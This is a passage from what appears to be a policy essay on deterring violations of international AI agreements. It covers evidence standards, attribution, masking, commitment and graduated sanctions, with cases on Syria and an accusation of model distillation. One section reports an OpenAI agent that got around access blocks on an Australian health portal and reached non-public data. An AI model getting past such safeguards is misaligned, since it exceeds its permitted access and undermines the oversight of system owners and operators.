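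The result depends heavily on how often the log produces proof. The table below extends the example to other rates, keeping the total share of attacks the responder notices at 75%. Only the first and third rows come from the paper.

| Share of attacks that produce proof | Likelihood ratio of an ordinary alarm | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 25% |
| 10% | 2.6 | 28% |
| 25% | 2.0 | 33% |
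| 30% | 1.8 | 36% |
| More than 33% | below 1.7 | 0% |

If more than a third of attacks leave proof in the log, the threat of punishment after proof deters the suspect, and the responder can safely ignore ordinary alarms. This threshold is the suspect's gain from an attack divided by the sanction, so for the same sanction, a larger gain requires a log that proves a larger share of attacks. A log that proves a smaller share than the threshold can be worse than having no log.

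A higher evidence bar makes the problem much worse. While proof is too rare to deter by itself, violations settle at the level where

odds of a violation = odds required by the bar ÷ likelihood ratio of the weaker evidence

A responder that requires 95% confidence needs odds of 19 to 1. In the same example, the suspect would then attack 86% of the time without the log and 90% with it. These figures also extend the paper's example. Ordinary alarms eventually meet this threshold, but only because violations have become so common that almost every alarm is genuine.

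The size of the sanction does not appear in this formula. If the sanction doubled, the responder would need to punish only half as often to keep the suspect indifferent, and the suspect would attack as often as before. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, credit this argument to a 1989 article by Tsebelis about fines and policing. They add that the result is extreme, and that in a more realistic model heavier fines reduce both crime and enforcement. Still, the result is another reason to doubt that harsher sanctions can make up for requiring high confidence.

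### Which improvements in evidence help

The example assumes that violators know what the responder can detect. A responder that secretly improved its evidence could only benefit, because suspects would not adjust their behavior. Baliga and colleagues consider complete ignorance unrealistic and expect the same effects if attackers have a rough idea of the responder's abilities. The parties to an AI agreement would probably know more, since they would negotiate the inspections and logging themselves. Only national intelligence services could keep their methods hidden.

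In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, even when everyone knows about the improvement, because each remaining alarm is more convincing. If the false-alarm rate in the original example fell from 25% to 12.5%, the alarm's likelihood ratio would double to 6 and attacks would fall from 25% to 14%. For AI agreements, this is an argument for spending on ways to rule out innocent explanations, such as declarations that inspectors can check against power use, as well as on ways to prove guilt.

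Detecting more attacks also helps if the responder can always identify who carried out the newly detected ones, or if its ability to identify culprits does not depend on how many attacks it detects. Detecting more attacks can backfire if the additional ones are especially hard to attribute.

### How suspects shelter one another

Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical Iran that faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% confident who attacked. At first, Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes half. Iran misses a third of the Israeli attacks. Iran is 76% confident when the evidence points to Israel and certain when it points to Saudi Arabia, so it retaliates in both cases.

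Then Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but they look Saudi. If both countries kept attacking at their previous rates, only 38% of Saudi-looking attacks would be Saudi. Iran therefore stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which then attacks at every opportunity. Some of these additional attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack came from Israel falls to 62%. Although Iran detects more attacks than before, it stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

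This happens because suspicion of one party reduces suspicion of the others. If one suspect becomes more aggressive, the responder attributes more of the ambiguous attacks to it, so the others can attack at less risk. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe the responder as having a "finite supply" of suspicion. A responder that watched only its most dangerous rival would encourage smaller rivals to attack, and their attacks would make the dangerous rival's harder to attribute.

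Some AI red lines are more exposed to this problem than others. An AI-enabled cyberattack like the one on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions may have a dozen plausible culprits. If an undeclared data centre is discovered, the obvious suspect is the government of the country where it stands, although that government could blame a foreign customer renting the chips.

Suspects can also deliberately hide behind others by running a false-flag operation that imitates someone else's methods. In the model, the best suspects to imitate are aggressive, easy to imitate, and easy to detect and identify. An easily identified suspect is useful to imitate because its own attacks nearly always produce evidence pointing to it, so the responder readily believes that evidence and hardly suspects anyone else. According to American officials, Russian hackers imitated such a suspect when they routed their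 attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean addresses.

Someone can also stage a false flag to get the party it imitates punished. Baliga observes in Kellogg Insight that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have reason to stage a hack that looked Chinese. An opponent of an AI agreement could try to wreck it in the same way, and could do so more easily if the members had promised to act on weak evidence.

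### Promising a response in advance

A responder that could commit to its response before any violation would consider how well its threats deter, which it has no reason to do afterwards. Baliga and colleagues prove that no suspect attacks more often with such a commitment than without it. After some kinds of evidence, the responder punishes each suspect at least as often as it would without the commitment, but after others it may punish less often.

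The example has one suspect, which gets an opportunity to attack half the time. Its gain from attacking is equally likely to be 1/4 or 1. The confidence the responder requires before it responds also varies, perhaps with domestic politics, and is equally likely to be 40% or 80%.

| Evidence | Chance after an attack | Chance without one | Punishment rate with no promise | Punishment rate under the best promise |
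|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Strong | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If the responder has made no promise, ambiguous evidence makes it 50% confident and strong evidence makes it 75% confident. It punishes in both cases if it requires 40% confidence, and in neither if it requires 80%. Attacking raises the suspect's chance of punishment by only 1/6, so the suspect attacks at every opportunity.

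Under the best promise, the responder punishes three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence. An attack then raises the chance of punishment by (1/2 − 1/6) × 3/4, or 1/4, which is enough to deter the suspect when its gain is 1/4. The suspect attacks at only half of its opportunities, so the overall probability of an attack falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The probability that the responder punishes an innocent suspect also falls, from 12.5% to 9.4%.

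The responder loses no deterrence by ignoring ambiguous evidence, because that evidence is equally likely whether or not there was an attack. The promise is harder to keep when the evidence is strong. Attacks are now rarer, so even strong evidence leaves the responder only 50% confident that one occurred. If its threshold is 80%, it would prefer to wait, but to keep the promise it has to punish half the time anyway.

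*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, a policy essay by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, recommends that the United States commit to retaliating more than it would later want to after clearly attributable attacks, and less after very ambiguous ones. It recommends directing the extra threats at the adversaries that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. A threat may dissuade a state that is nearly indifferent about attacking, but not one that will attack whatever happens.

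A commitment would also remove the harm done by the chip log in the earlier example. The responder could deter every attack by promising to punish all proven attacks and a third of ordinary alarms. Without the log, it would have to punish two thirds of alarms, so innocent suspects would be twice as likely to be punished. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI advisers. In one of its games, an adviser that privately tells the defender the truth lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2, because the attacker knows about the adviser and adjusts. The adviser can fix this by committing in advance to reveal nothing useful.

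### Punishing when everyone knows that nobody cheated

If a promise to punish deters every violation, only innocent parties are left to punish, as in Lando's argument about courts, and the promise becomes hard to keep. Economists found the same problem when they studied cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to restrict output and keep prices high.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose firms cannot see how much their rivals produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a member cheats by producing too much but also when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period, which lowers everyone's profits, and then return to the cartel. Producing too much would make such a period more likely, and the terms of the agreement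 make that risk just large enough to outweigh the extra profit.

No firm ever cheats in this model, and every firm knows this, so when the price falls they know that demand was weak. They start a price war anyway, because if they didn't, low prices would no longer have consequences and cheating would become profitable. In an example that Green and Porter say roughly matches estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

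The cartel can carry out this threat because each firm does best by competing once the others have started. An AI agreement could copy this by suspending its limits for every member for some months after a sufficiently suspicious finding, without anyone having to decide who was guilty. But a price war costs the firms only profits, while a few months of unrestricted AI development could produce the system that the red line was meant to prevent.

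Returning to cooperation may also be difficult. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested the theory experimentally and found some support for it, but the participants' behaviour fit permanent price wars better than temporary ones. If governments behaved the same way, the first serious false alarm would end the agreement.

### Whether states could keep the promise

The payoffs in Gan's model of an AI pause give a sense of how tempting it would be for a country to wait if it doubted a finding, though the calculation here is not in Gan's paper. Restarting is worth 1.0, while waiting is worth 0.6 if the rival is really advancing and 2.5 if it is not. A country that cares only about these payoffs will restart when it is more than 79% confident that the rival is advancing, because 1.5 ÷ 1.9 is 0.79. If it had promised to restart at 60% confidence, keeping that promise at 60%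 would give it 1.0, while waiting would give it an expected 1.36.

Governments can bind themselves. Baliga and colleagues mention military doctrines that penalise commanders who depart from them, and delegating decisions about cyber retaliation to officers who need little civilian approval. These work best when one government can act quickly by itself. A chip cut-off needs several governments and many companies to cooperate for months or years, and any of them could reconsider if they began to doubt the evidence.

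A public declaration may not be enough either. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) studied a defender that can advertise its ability to retaliate but cannot reliably tell who attacked it. In some equilibria, the advertising deters attacks. In another, the defender benefits by luring the attacker into attacking more.

A promise to impose a sanction is easiest to believe when the responder already wants to impose it, as with an American promise to restrict chip sales to China. But such a sanction would look like a pretext, and China would have less reason to comply if it expected the restrictions anyway.

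Both Baliga and colleagues and Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that a responder will want to punish a violator once it is sure of the violator's guilt. That is doubtful when the violator is a nuclear-armed state that could retaliate, and a promise to punish on weaker evidence is even harder to believe. Concern for reputation could help, because a responder that expects many similar cases gains more from being firm in each one. It would help less with the gravest AI red lines, where there may be few cases and the first could be decisive.

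Promises to impose smaller, reversible measures seem much easier to keep. But in Baliga and colleagues' model, adding a weaker sanction can reduce deterrence if the responder uses it instead of a stronger one.

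## How violators make evidence ambiguous

The strength of the evidence depends partly on luck and partly on how well the responder looks for it, but a violator can also weaken it. *Masking* is anything a violator does to make its violation look more like permitted conduct. A violator may also prefer *deniable conduct*, which it arranges so that it remains credible that the conduct was innocent or that someone else was responsible.

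*Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico 2006) criticized theories of law enforcement for focusing on how investigators find evidence and too rarely considering how violators hide it. A high evidence bar makes covering up a violation easier, because the violator can look suspicious and still avoid sanctions as long as the responder isn't nearly certain.

### Ways to stay below the bar

A violator can split a forbidden project into pieces that are each permitted or at least unremarkable, which works best when nobody combines the evidence about them. Suppose four governments each hold one finding about the same project, and each finding is twice as likely if the project breaks the rules than if it doesn't. A government that was 50% confident of a violation would be only 67% confident after its own finding. If the findings are independent, all four together have a likelihood ratio of 16, which would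 make the same government 94% confident.

In February 2026, the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of improperly extracting the capabilities of its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges on roughly 24,000 fake accounts, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy paying customer could easily produce.

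Violators can also act through intermediaries, such as a contractor, a subsidiary or a data centre in another country. The responder may then be sure that someone crossed the red line but unable to show who ordered it. The violator only has to hide its connection to the intermediary, whereas a false flag requires imitating another suspect. However, using an intermediary adds another party that might reveal the connection.

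A third method is to choose acts that have a lawful use. In the earlier example, 40% of guilty sites and 5% of honest ones showed the suspicious power pattern, giving a likelihood ratio of 8. If violators mixed in enough ordinary business that only 10% of their sites showed the pattern, the ratio would fall to 2. A responder that was initially 10% confident of a violation would then be 18% confident after seeing the pattern, instead of 47%.

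Violators would benefit just as much if honest conduct looked more suspicious. If 20% of honest sites showed the pattern and violators did no masking, the ratio would again be 2. A government could make honest sites look suspicious by keeping all its data centres secret, including the lawful ones. It might also keep them secret to protect military or commercial information, so the secrecy would be weak evidence of a violation.

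Much of the evidence in corporate cases consists of records, and firms can destroy them or avoid creating them. Sanchirico cites a manual in which the railway company Union Pacific, facing lawsuits over accidents at crossings, told its investigators that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence." The accounting firm Arthur Andersen went further when it learned of an official inquiry into its client Enron. According to the US government, it shredded papers in bulk and deleted tens of thousands of emails and other files, at least three times its usual rate. (The Supreme Court later overturned the firm's conviction because the jury instructions were too broad.)

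These tactics also make the violator's own work harder. A team that writes nothing down forgets what it agreed and repeats its mistakes. Lying takes work because a successful liar has to check in advance every detail an investigator might check. Sanchirico thinks telling an undetected lie probably takes at least as many hours as detecting one would. These difficulties seem likely to be serious for a large AI project, which needs many engineers to share results and would need all of them to keep the secret.

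### When an AI agent breaks the rules

A violator that cannot hide an act can still claim it was an accident. Autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks without a person approving every step, make this excuse more believable because they sometimes break rules without being told to.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking for information on public medicine spending during an internal evaluation. A statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, blocked its access to some of the data. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent found a way around the blocks. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard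 Marles called the impact relatively minor.

The government did not detect the breach. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing its models' misbehaviour and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). It sent the report to a public mailbox that researchers normally use to disclose security flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Albanese announced an investigation that would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A taskforce is considering whether anyone committed an offence and whether Australian law suits AI agents.

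Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI wanted the breach. The data had little value, and the company reported the incident itself. But if another company or a state used an agent to break into a government system on purpose, the victim's logs might look the same, showing an agent that was refused access and then got around the block. As evidence of intent, those logs would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Better evidence would include the agent's instructions, the behaviour its training had rewarded and its operators' messages to each other. The suspect would hold all of this and could spend weeks supposedly investigating before anyone else asked for it.

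A state's claim that a violation was accidental becomes less convincing with repetition. If an apparent accident that benefits a state is twice as likely when the state intended it, three independent ones are eight times as likely when the state intended them. Several accidents with a common cause, such as the same flaw in training, would be much weaker evidence of intent.

If a red line did not depend on intent, like those in the IDAIS statement, a violator could not defend itself by claiming an accident. But an honest developer facing the top sanction for an accident would have a strong reason not to report it, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it.

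### Masking in the running example

In the running example, which is still purely illustrative, evidence scores centre on 0 for compliance and 1.5 for a violation, and the state weighs a gain of 0.3 against a sanction of 1. Suppose that masking costs nothing and moves the violator's centre to 0.75, halving the distance between the two curves:

| Evidence bar | Chance of sanction if it violates openly | Chance if it violates and masks | Chance if it complies | Deterrence margin without masking | Deterrence margin with masking |
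|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 87.0% | 64.6% | 35.4% | 0.516 | 0.292 |
| 0.75 | 77.3% | 50.0% | 22.7% | 0.547 | 0.273 |
| 1.5 | 50.0% | 22.7% | 6.7% | 0.433 | 0.160 |
| 2.0 | 30.9% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 0.286 | 0.083 |
| 2.5 | 15.9% | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.152 | 0.034 |

At the high bar of 2.5, masking reduces the violator's chance of being sanctioned from about one in six to one in 25, and reduces the margin from 0.152 to 0.034. The responder would then need a sanction of almost 9 to deter the violator, compared with about 2 without masking.

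Lowering the bar doesn't deter this violator. The best single bar is now 0.375, midway between the two curves, and even there the margin of 0.292 is slightly below the gain of 0.3. At that bar, the responder would also sanction more than a third of compliant states.

Masking reduces the margin most when the bar is high. It halves the margin at a bar of 0.75 but removes nearly four fifths at 2.5, because a violator who masks has to be unusually unlucky to leave enough evidence to reach that score. A drafter who tested a high bar against careless violators would therefore greatly overestimate how well it deters careful ones.

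*Mimicking, errors, and the optimal standard of proof* (Mungan and Samuel, 2019) finds that when guilty defendants can spend resources to look innocent, the best standard of proof is weaker than preponderance of the evidence. Most other work on the costs of enforcement favours a stronger standard. Mungan and Samuel's result suggests that the responder should accept weaker evidence when it expects masking.

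Mungan (2020) reached the opposite conclusion about a different kind of avoidance, in which people pay to reduce their chance of an audit. Innocent people may pay too, and everyone pays more if an audit is likely to end in a conviction. A stronger standard of proof reduces that spending, so the best standard is stronger than the one that maximizes deterrence.

Both kinds of avoidance could occur under an AI agreement, since a state might disguise a data centre so that inspectors found nothing suspicious, or try to keep them away. The running example supports part of Mungan's argument, because masking reduces the chance of a sanction by 27 percentage points at a bar of 0.75 but by only 12 at a bar of 2.5. A high bar can therefore discourage spending on masking, but partly because violators are already likely to escape a sanction without it.

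### When a harsher sanction buys more concealment

Masking usually costs something, so a violator will pay for it only if it reduces the expected sanction by more than it costs. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added such spending to a standard model of law enforcement. In a later version of the model, Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, have each offender choose the amount of avoidance that minimises

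chance of detection × sanction + spending on avoidance

The offender keeps spending on avoiding detection until one more euro reduces the expected sanction by only one euro. A larger sanction makes each percentage point off the chance of detection worth more, so the offender spends more. Malik concluded that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best, because it can lead offenders to waste resources on hiding.

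Suppose that masking reduces the violator's payoff by 0.2 in the running example and that the bar is 2.5. With a sanction of 1, masking would lower the violator's expected sanction by only about 0.12, so it doesn't mask. If the responder doubles the sanction to 2, the reduction grows to about 0.24 and masking becomes worthwhile. A sanction of 2 would have been just large enough to deter a violator that couldn't mask. A violator that masks loses 0.2 to masking and 0.068 to additional expected sanctions, which leaves 0.032 of its gain of 0.3. The responder would need a sanction of almost 3 to deter it.

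The harsher sanction still has some effect, since the value of violating falls from 0.148 to 0.032 and a state with a smaller gain would now comply. Friehe and Miceli show that when someone makes a single choice whether to offend, extra avoidance cannot by itself make a harsher sanction increase crime. The offender could have spent the same money on avoidance under the milder sanction, so the harsher one offers no new way to become better off. In their model, crime can rise only if the authorities reduce enforcement, which they may do if concealment makes it less productive. For example, a responder whose inspections kept finding nothing might stop paying for them.

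Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, found that harsher punishment or more enforcement can increase crime when offenders can engage in avoidance. An extension of the running example, which is not from their paper, shows how this can happen when a violator chooses how many violations to commit. Suppose the state has two opportunities to cross the red line. The first is worth 0.3 and the second 0.1, and the responder judges and sanctions each violation separately. A single payment of 0.2 masks both. The table gives the state's expected benefit compared with complying:

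| What the state does | Sanction of 1 | Sanction of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One violation without masking | **0.148** | 0.071 |
| Two violations without masking | 0.095 | −0.057 |
| One violation with masking | 0.066 | 0.049 |
| Two violations with masking | 0.132 | **0.098** |

With a sanction of 1, the state does best by violating once, openly. Raising the sanction to 1.5 makes concealment worthwhile, and once the state conceals its violations, a second one gains it 0.1 and adds only 0.051 to its expected sanctions. The harsher sanction therefore doubles the number of violations. Deterring both would require a sanction of almost 3.

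This happens only with certain numbers, and with many others the harsher sanction would reduce violations. But the pattern seems plausible for AI, because a government that had built a secret supply of chips or a network of intermediaries could use it again at little extra cost.

Raising the sanction would also make the results of enforcement hard to interpret. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, extended Malik's model and found that harsher policies could reduce arrests while crime increased. Members of an AI agreement might see confirmed violations fall after they raised the sanction and wrongly conclude that the increase was working.

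Nussim and Tabbach recommend making lawful alternatives more attractive, which reduces both crime and avoidance. Suppose the state could earn 0.2 from a lawful project that needs the same chips as the forbidden run. The first violation would then be worth only 0.1 more than complying, which is less than both the margin of 0.152 at the high bar and the cost of masking. The responder would deter the state without better evidence or a larger sanction, although somebody would have to pay for the lawful project.

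Enforcers could also make concealment harder. Sanchirico recommends investigative procedures that exploit people's limited memories and the difficulty of keeping conspirators together. For example, inspectors could interview engineers separately and compare their accounts, which would be harder to prepare for than a tour of the building. But punishing concealment directly, for instance by penalising obstruction of inspections, can give violators a reason to hide the concealment too.

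### Syria's chemical weapons

On 20 August 2012, President Barack Obama said that a red line for the United States was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" in Syria's civil war. He said this would change his "calculus" and threatened "enormous consequences" (Democracy Now!, *Obama Threatens Military Action if Syria Uses Chemical Weapons*, 2012). ABC News' *President Obama's 'Red Line'* (2013) later pointed out that neither the line nor the consequences were entirely clear.

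Reports of small chemical attacks followed. In April 2013 the White House told senators that US intelligence agencies assessed "with varying degrees of confidence" that the Syrian government had used small amounts of sarin, a nerve agent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House suspects Syria used chemical weapons, seeks inquiry* (2013), officials called for a broader United Nations investigation and avoided declaring that Syria had crossed the red line.

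In the White House's *Background Conference Call by White House Official on Syria*, an unnamed official explained the hesitation to reporters. The agencies had physiological samples but did not know everyone who had handled them, so they could not confirm how the victims had been exposed. The official had much less doubt about the culprit, because President Bashar al-Assad's government controlled Syria's chemical weapons and any use had "very likely" originated with it. But the official said the United States needed "airtight" information because of its history with intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, which plainly included the claims about Iraq.

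One reporter immediately asked whether Assad might feel emboldened during the weeks or months an investigation could take. Another cited Senator Dianne Feinstein's warning that Syria would see no penalty for limited use, and asked whether anyone could meet such a standard in a country at war. The official replied that there were ways to establish the facts even in those conditions, and that Assad should know the world was watching closely.

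Assad's government denied using chemical weapons and blamed rebels. It had said it would support a UN investigation, but the White House complained that the investigators did not have the access they needed. A government can support an inquiry to look innocent at little risk if it can also limit what the investigators see.

In an updated assessment on 13 June, the White House said US intelligence agencies now had high confidence that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons on a small scale several times (*Text of White House Statement on Chemical Weapons in Syria*, reprinted by TRANSCEND Media Service, 2013). In response, the United States promised the opposition more support, including military support, but did not attack Syria.

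On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. Nine days later, in *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Toomas Hendrik Ilves of Estonia*, Obama (2013) announced high confidence that the Syrian government had carried out the attack and killed well over 1,000 people. By 9 September, according to a speech by his national security adviser, Rice (2013), he had decided that limited military action was in the national interest. He had asked Congress to authorise it, but before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria accepted, joined the treaty that bans them and handed over the stockpile it declared.

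The Syrian government did not stop using chemical weapons. International investigators later held it responsible for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. After the sarin attack, the United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base.

The early attacks fit the theory of masking well. They were small, the war made it hard to collect samples, and the United States said openly that it would wait for stronger proof. Assad could reasonably have concluded that limited use was safe for a while.

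But the wording of the threat explains the small attacks at least as well. "A whole bunch" suggests that small amounts might not cross the line, so Syria may have been testing what the United States would tolerate rather than what it could prove. The Syrian government was also losing ground in the war and may have been willing to take a large risk.

The high bar explains Ghouta much less well. By then the United States had reached high confidence about the earlier attacks and had responded mildly. A government mainly concerned with keeping the evidence ambiguous would also have been unlikely to kill so many people beside its own capital while UN inspectors were staying there. The Syrian government's doubt that the United States was willing to fight explains more of what happened, including the attacks after 2013. Waiting for proof may have added to that doubt, because the Syrian government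 would have had trouble telling caution from unwillingness.

The threat still had some effect. Once the evidence was strong and an attack on Syria seemed likely, Assad gave up most of his chemical arsenal.

### The accusation against Moonshot

In July 2026 the United States accused Moonshot, a Beijing AI company, of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually to get similar abilities at a much lower cost. The United States and China have no agreement that forbids distillation or sets the evidence required to punish it, so this is a trade dispute and not a breach of an agreed red line. Still, it shows how governments handle an accusation about AI that outsiders cannot check.

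Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which it said performed almost as well as Fable. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said the government had "information" that Moonshot had covertly distilled Fable on a large scale to develop K3. He added that the company had used servers with restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Treasury Secretary Bessent said the same day that he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklisting. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* described the threat as part of a growing American effort to deter distillation.

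*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026, South China Morning Post) reports that Kratsios did not publish evidence that K3 contained Fable's outputs. Researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had time to use Fable, and some found it implausible. About a month before K3 came out, the US government had withdrawn Fable over security concerns. If Moonshot had finished most of K3's training before it first had access to Fable, the accusation would be wrong or at least exaggerated.

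A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and said that China respected intellectual property. Moonshot did not immediately comment.

The July announcements threatened blacklisting and sanctions but imposed neither, and it is unclear as of December 2026 whether either followed. The November limits on renting chips abroad cover the kind of access that Kratsios said Moonshot had used in Thailand, but they apply to Chinese firms in general, so they are not a penalty for distilling Fable. Moonshot released a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The release does not show whether the company distilled Fable or has changed how it trains its models.

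Distillation is easy to mask because the violator sends questions to a model and receives answers, as every customer does, and can spread the questions over many accounts. Anthropic's logs may contain the best evidence, but Anthropic competes with Moonshot and would benefit from sanctions against it. The American government may also have intelligence that it doesn't want to reveal. An outsider who has seen neither the logs nor the intelligence can give the accusation only limited weight, and other members of an AI agreement would be in the same position.

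The case is weak evidence that a high evidence bar encourages violations. Washington can blacklist a foreign company without asking other governments, and Bessent threatened to do so before the public had seen any proof. If Moonshot did distil Fable, ordinary commercial motives seem enough to explain it. The State Department claimed in an April cable that distillation lets companies release models that seem comparable on some tests at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic had publicly accused Moonshot of distillation in February, but the known American reaction before July was mainly diplomatic, so Moonshot had no reason to expect a severe response. The accusation about Fable may also be false, in which case there was no violation to explain.

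Semafor's technology editor doubted that governments could stop distillation with measures designed for goods crossing a border and argued for stronger defences instead. If American developers could make their models harder to distil, violators would gain less from trying, and nobody would have to prove afterwards what had happened.

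## How costly a response to weak evidence must be to deter

A violator that masks its conduct expects, at worst, to look suspicious. A ladder of responses also penalizes looking suspicious, and it deters such a violator only if that penalty is severe enough. The running example, still purely illustrative, gives a figure for how severe it must be.

The top sanction costs the state 1 and requires a score of 2.5, and crossing the red line gains it 0.3. The deterrence margin of 0.152 falls short of the gain by 0.148. Now suppose the responder adds a low rung for scores between 0.75 and 2.5, where the evidence points towards a violation without reaching the bar for the top sanction. A violator that doesn't mask will land there 61.5% of the time and a compliant state 22.0% of the time, a difference of 39.4 percentage points. The low rung therefore adds 0.394 times its severity to the margin. To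 close the gap, it must cost

0.148 ÷ 0.394 ≈ 0.37

The response to weak evidence would have to hurt a violator more than a third as much as the top sanction. If the top sanction were a year without imported chips, this response would have to hurt as much as losing them for over four months. A request for an explanation and a guided tour might impose a loss of 0.02 on a violator, which would add less than 0.01 to the margin.

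A drafter might try to protect honest states by starting the low rung at a higher score. The table shows the severity it would then need:

| Score at which the low rung starts | Chance that an open violator lands on it | Chance that a compliant state does | Severity needed | Severity needed if the violator masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 71.1% | 34.8% | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| 0.75 | 61.5% | 22.0% | 0.37 | 1.11 |
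| 1.5 | 34.1% | 6.1% | 0.53 | 2.11 |
| 2.0 | 15.0% | 1.7% | 1.11 | 5.43 |

Against an open violator, the best starting point for the low rung is 0.75, because evidence at that level is equally likely with or without a violation (a likelihood ratio of 1). If the low rung started at 2.0, which corresponds to 87% confidence from an even prior, it would have to be harsher than the top sanction to deter.

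Masking has the same effect even when the low rung starts at 0.75. The threat of the top sanction contributes only 0.034, leaving a gap of 0.266. The violator receives the low-rung response 46% of the time, only 24 percentage points more often than a compliant state, so that response would have to impose a loss of 1.11 to close the gap. No ladder based on the score alone can deter this violator unless at least one of its responses imposes a loss greater than 1, because even the full top sanction, applied at the best single bar, falls just short.

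Milder low rungs can deter states with less to gain. For a state that would gain 0.2 from a violation, a low rung of 0.12 is enough to deter an open violation, and one of 0.69 is enough to deter a masked one. For a state with more to gain, a low rung is enough only if it is severe and something else limits masking.

### Penalising what the responder can prove

A responder that cannot prove a forbidden training run took place may easily be able to prove that guards turned its inspectors away, that three weeks of chip logs are missing, or that a large data centre was never declared. If the agreement makes each of these a breach in itself, the responder can impose a penalty without deciding whether a forbidden run took place. The parties must agree to these duties beforehand, because if nobody has promised to keep logs, a missing log is only weak evidence of a forbidden run.

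Suppose that masking in the running example always involves some obstruction of this kind, that the responder always sees it, and that the low rung imposes a loss of 0.37. A violator that masks then expects to lose about 0.12 more from sanctions than a compliant state does, which leaves it with about 0.18 of its gain. A penalty of about 0.18 for obstruction would remove the remaining gain. Masking reduces the violator's expected loss from sanctions by the same amount, from 0.39 to 0.21.

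A low rung of 0.37 and an obstruction penalty of 0.18 together are about half as large as the low rung of 1.11 needed to deter masking without the penalty. Neither is enough alone. With only the obstruction penalty, the state could violate openly and still gain 0.148 on net.

In practice, the responder will miss some obstruction and sometimes penalise an honest mistake. If it noticed only half of all obstruction, the penalty would have to double to about 0.35. If it also penalised one compliant state in ten for a lost log or a late declaration, the penalty would have to rise to 0.44.

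Some kinds of obstruction are much easier to detect than others. Inspectors know when they have been refused entry, and an auditor can notice a gap in a log, but a well-forged log has no gap, and an undeclared site counts as a breach only once somebody finds it. A violator that hides a prohibited run among ordinary commercial work may not obstruct anyone, so the penalty for obstruction would not apply.

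A penalty for refusing inspection may be large enough to deter a state from starting a forbidden run but too small to make it admit inspectors after it has started one. If inspectors would find proof 80% of the time, a guilty state that admits them faces an expected penalty of 80% of the full sanction. It will refuse unless the penalty for refusing is at least that large. An agreement meant to find existing violations as well as deter new ones must therefore punish a refused inspection almost as severely as a proven violation.

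### What the low rung could consist of

So far the low rung has been a loss that hurts guilty and innocent states equally. Suspending the benefits of an agreement, such as shared research or preferential trade, comes close to this. Other measures hurt a violator more than an honest state, so they can deter at a lower cost. The table compares five kinds, using the same scores and the same gain of 0.3:

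| Response to suspicious evidence | What it takes to deter an open violator | What it takes if the violator masks |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended benefits | A loss of 0.37 | A loss of 1.11 |
| Mandatory inspection, with the top sanction if it finds proof | Inspectors find proof at 24% of guilty sites | They find proof at 58% |
| Loss of chip or cloud access, which ends the forbidden run | The loss costs an honest state less than 0.17 | Not enough at any cost to honest states |
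| Shifted burden of proof | A penalty of 0.36 for failing to show innocence | A penalty of 0.89 |
| Top sanction after three suspicious findings in a row | A top sanction of 0.67 | A top sanction of 2.65 |

*Mandatory inspection* deters the most relative to the burden it places on honest states. An honest state faces some inconvenience and may have to reveal some secrets, while a guilty one risks the top sanction. The 24% figure holds only if inspectors never mistake lawful work for a violation and the state lets them in, so the deterrent effect of inspection depends on the penalty for refusing it.

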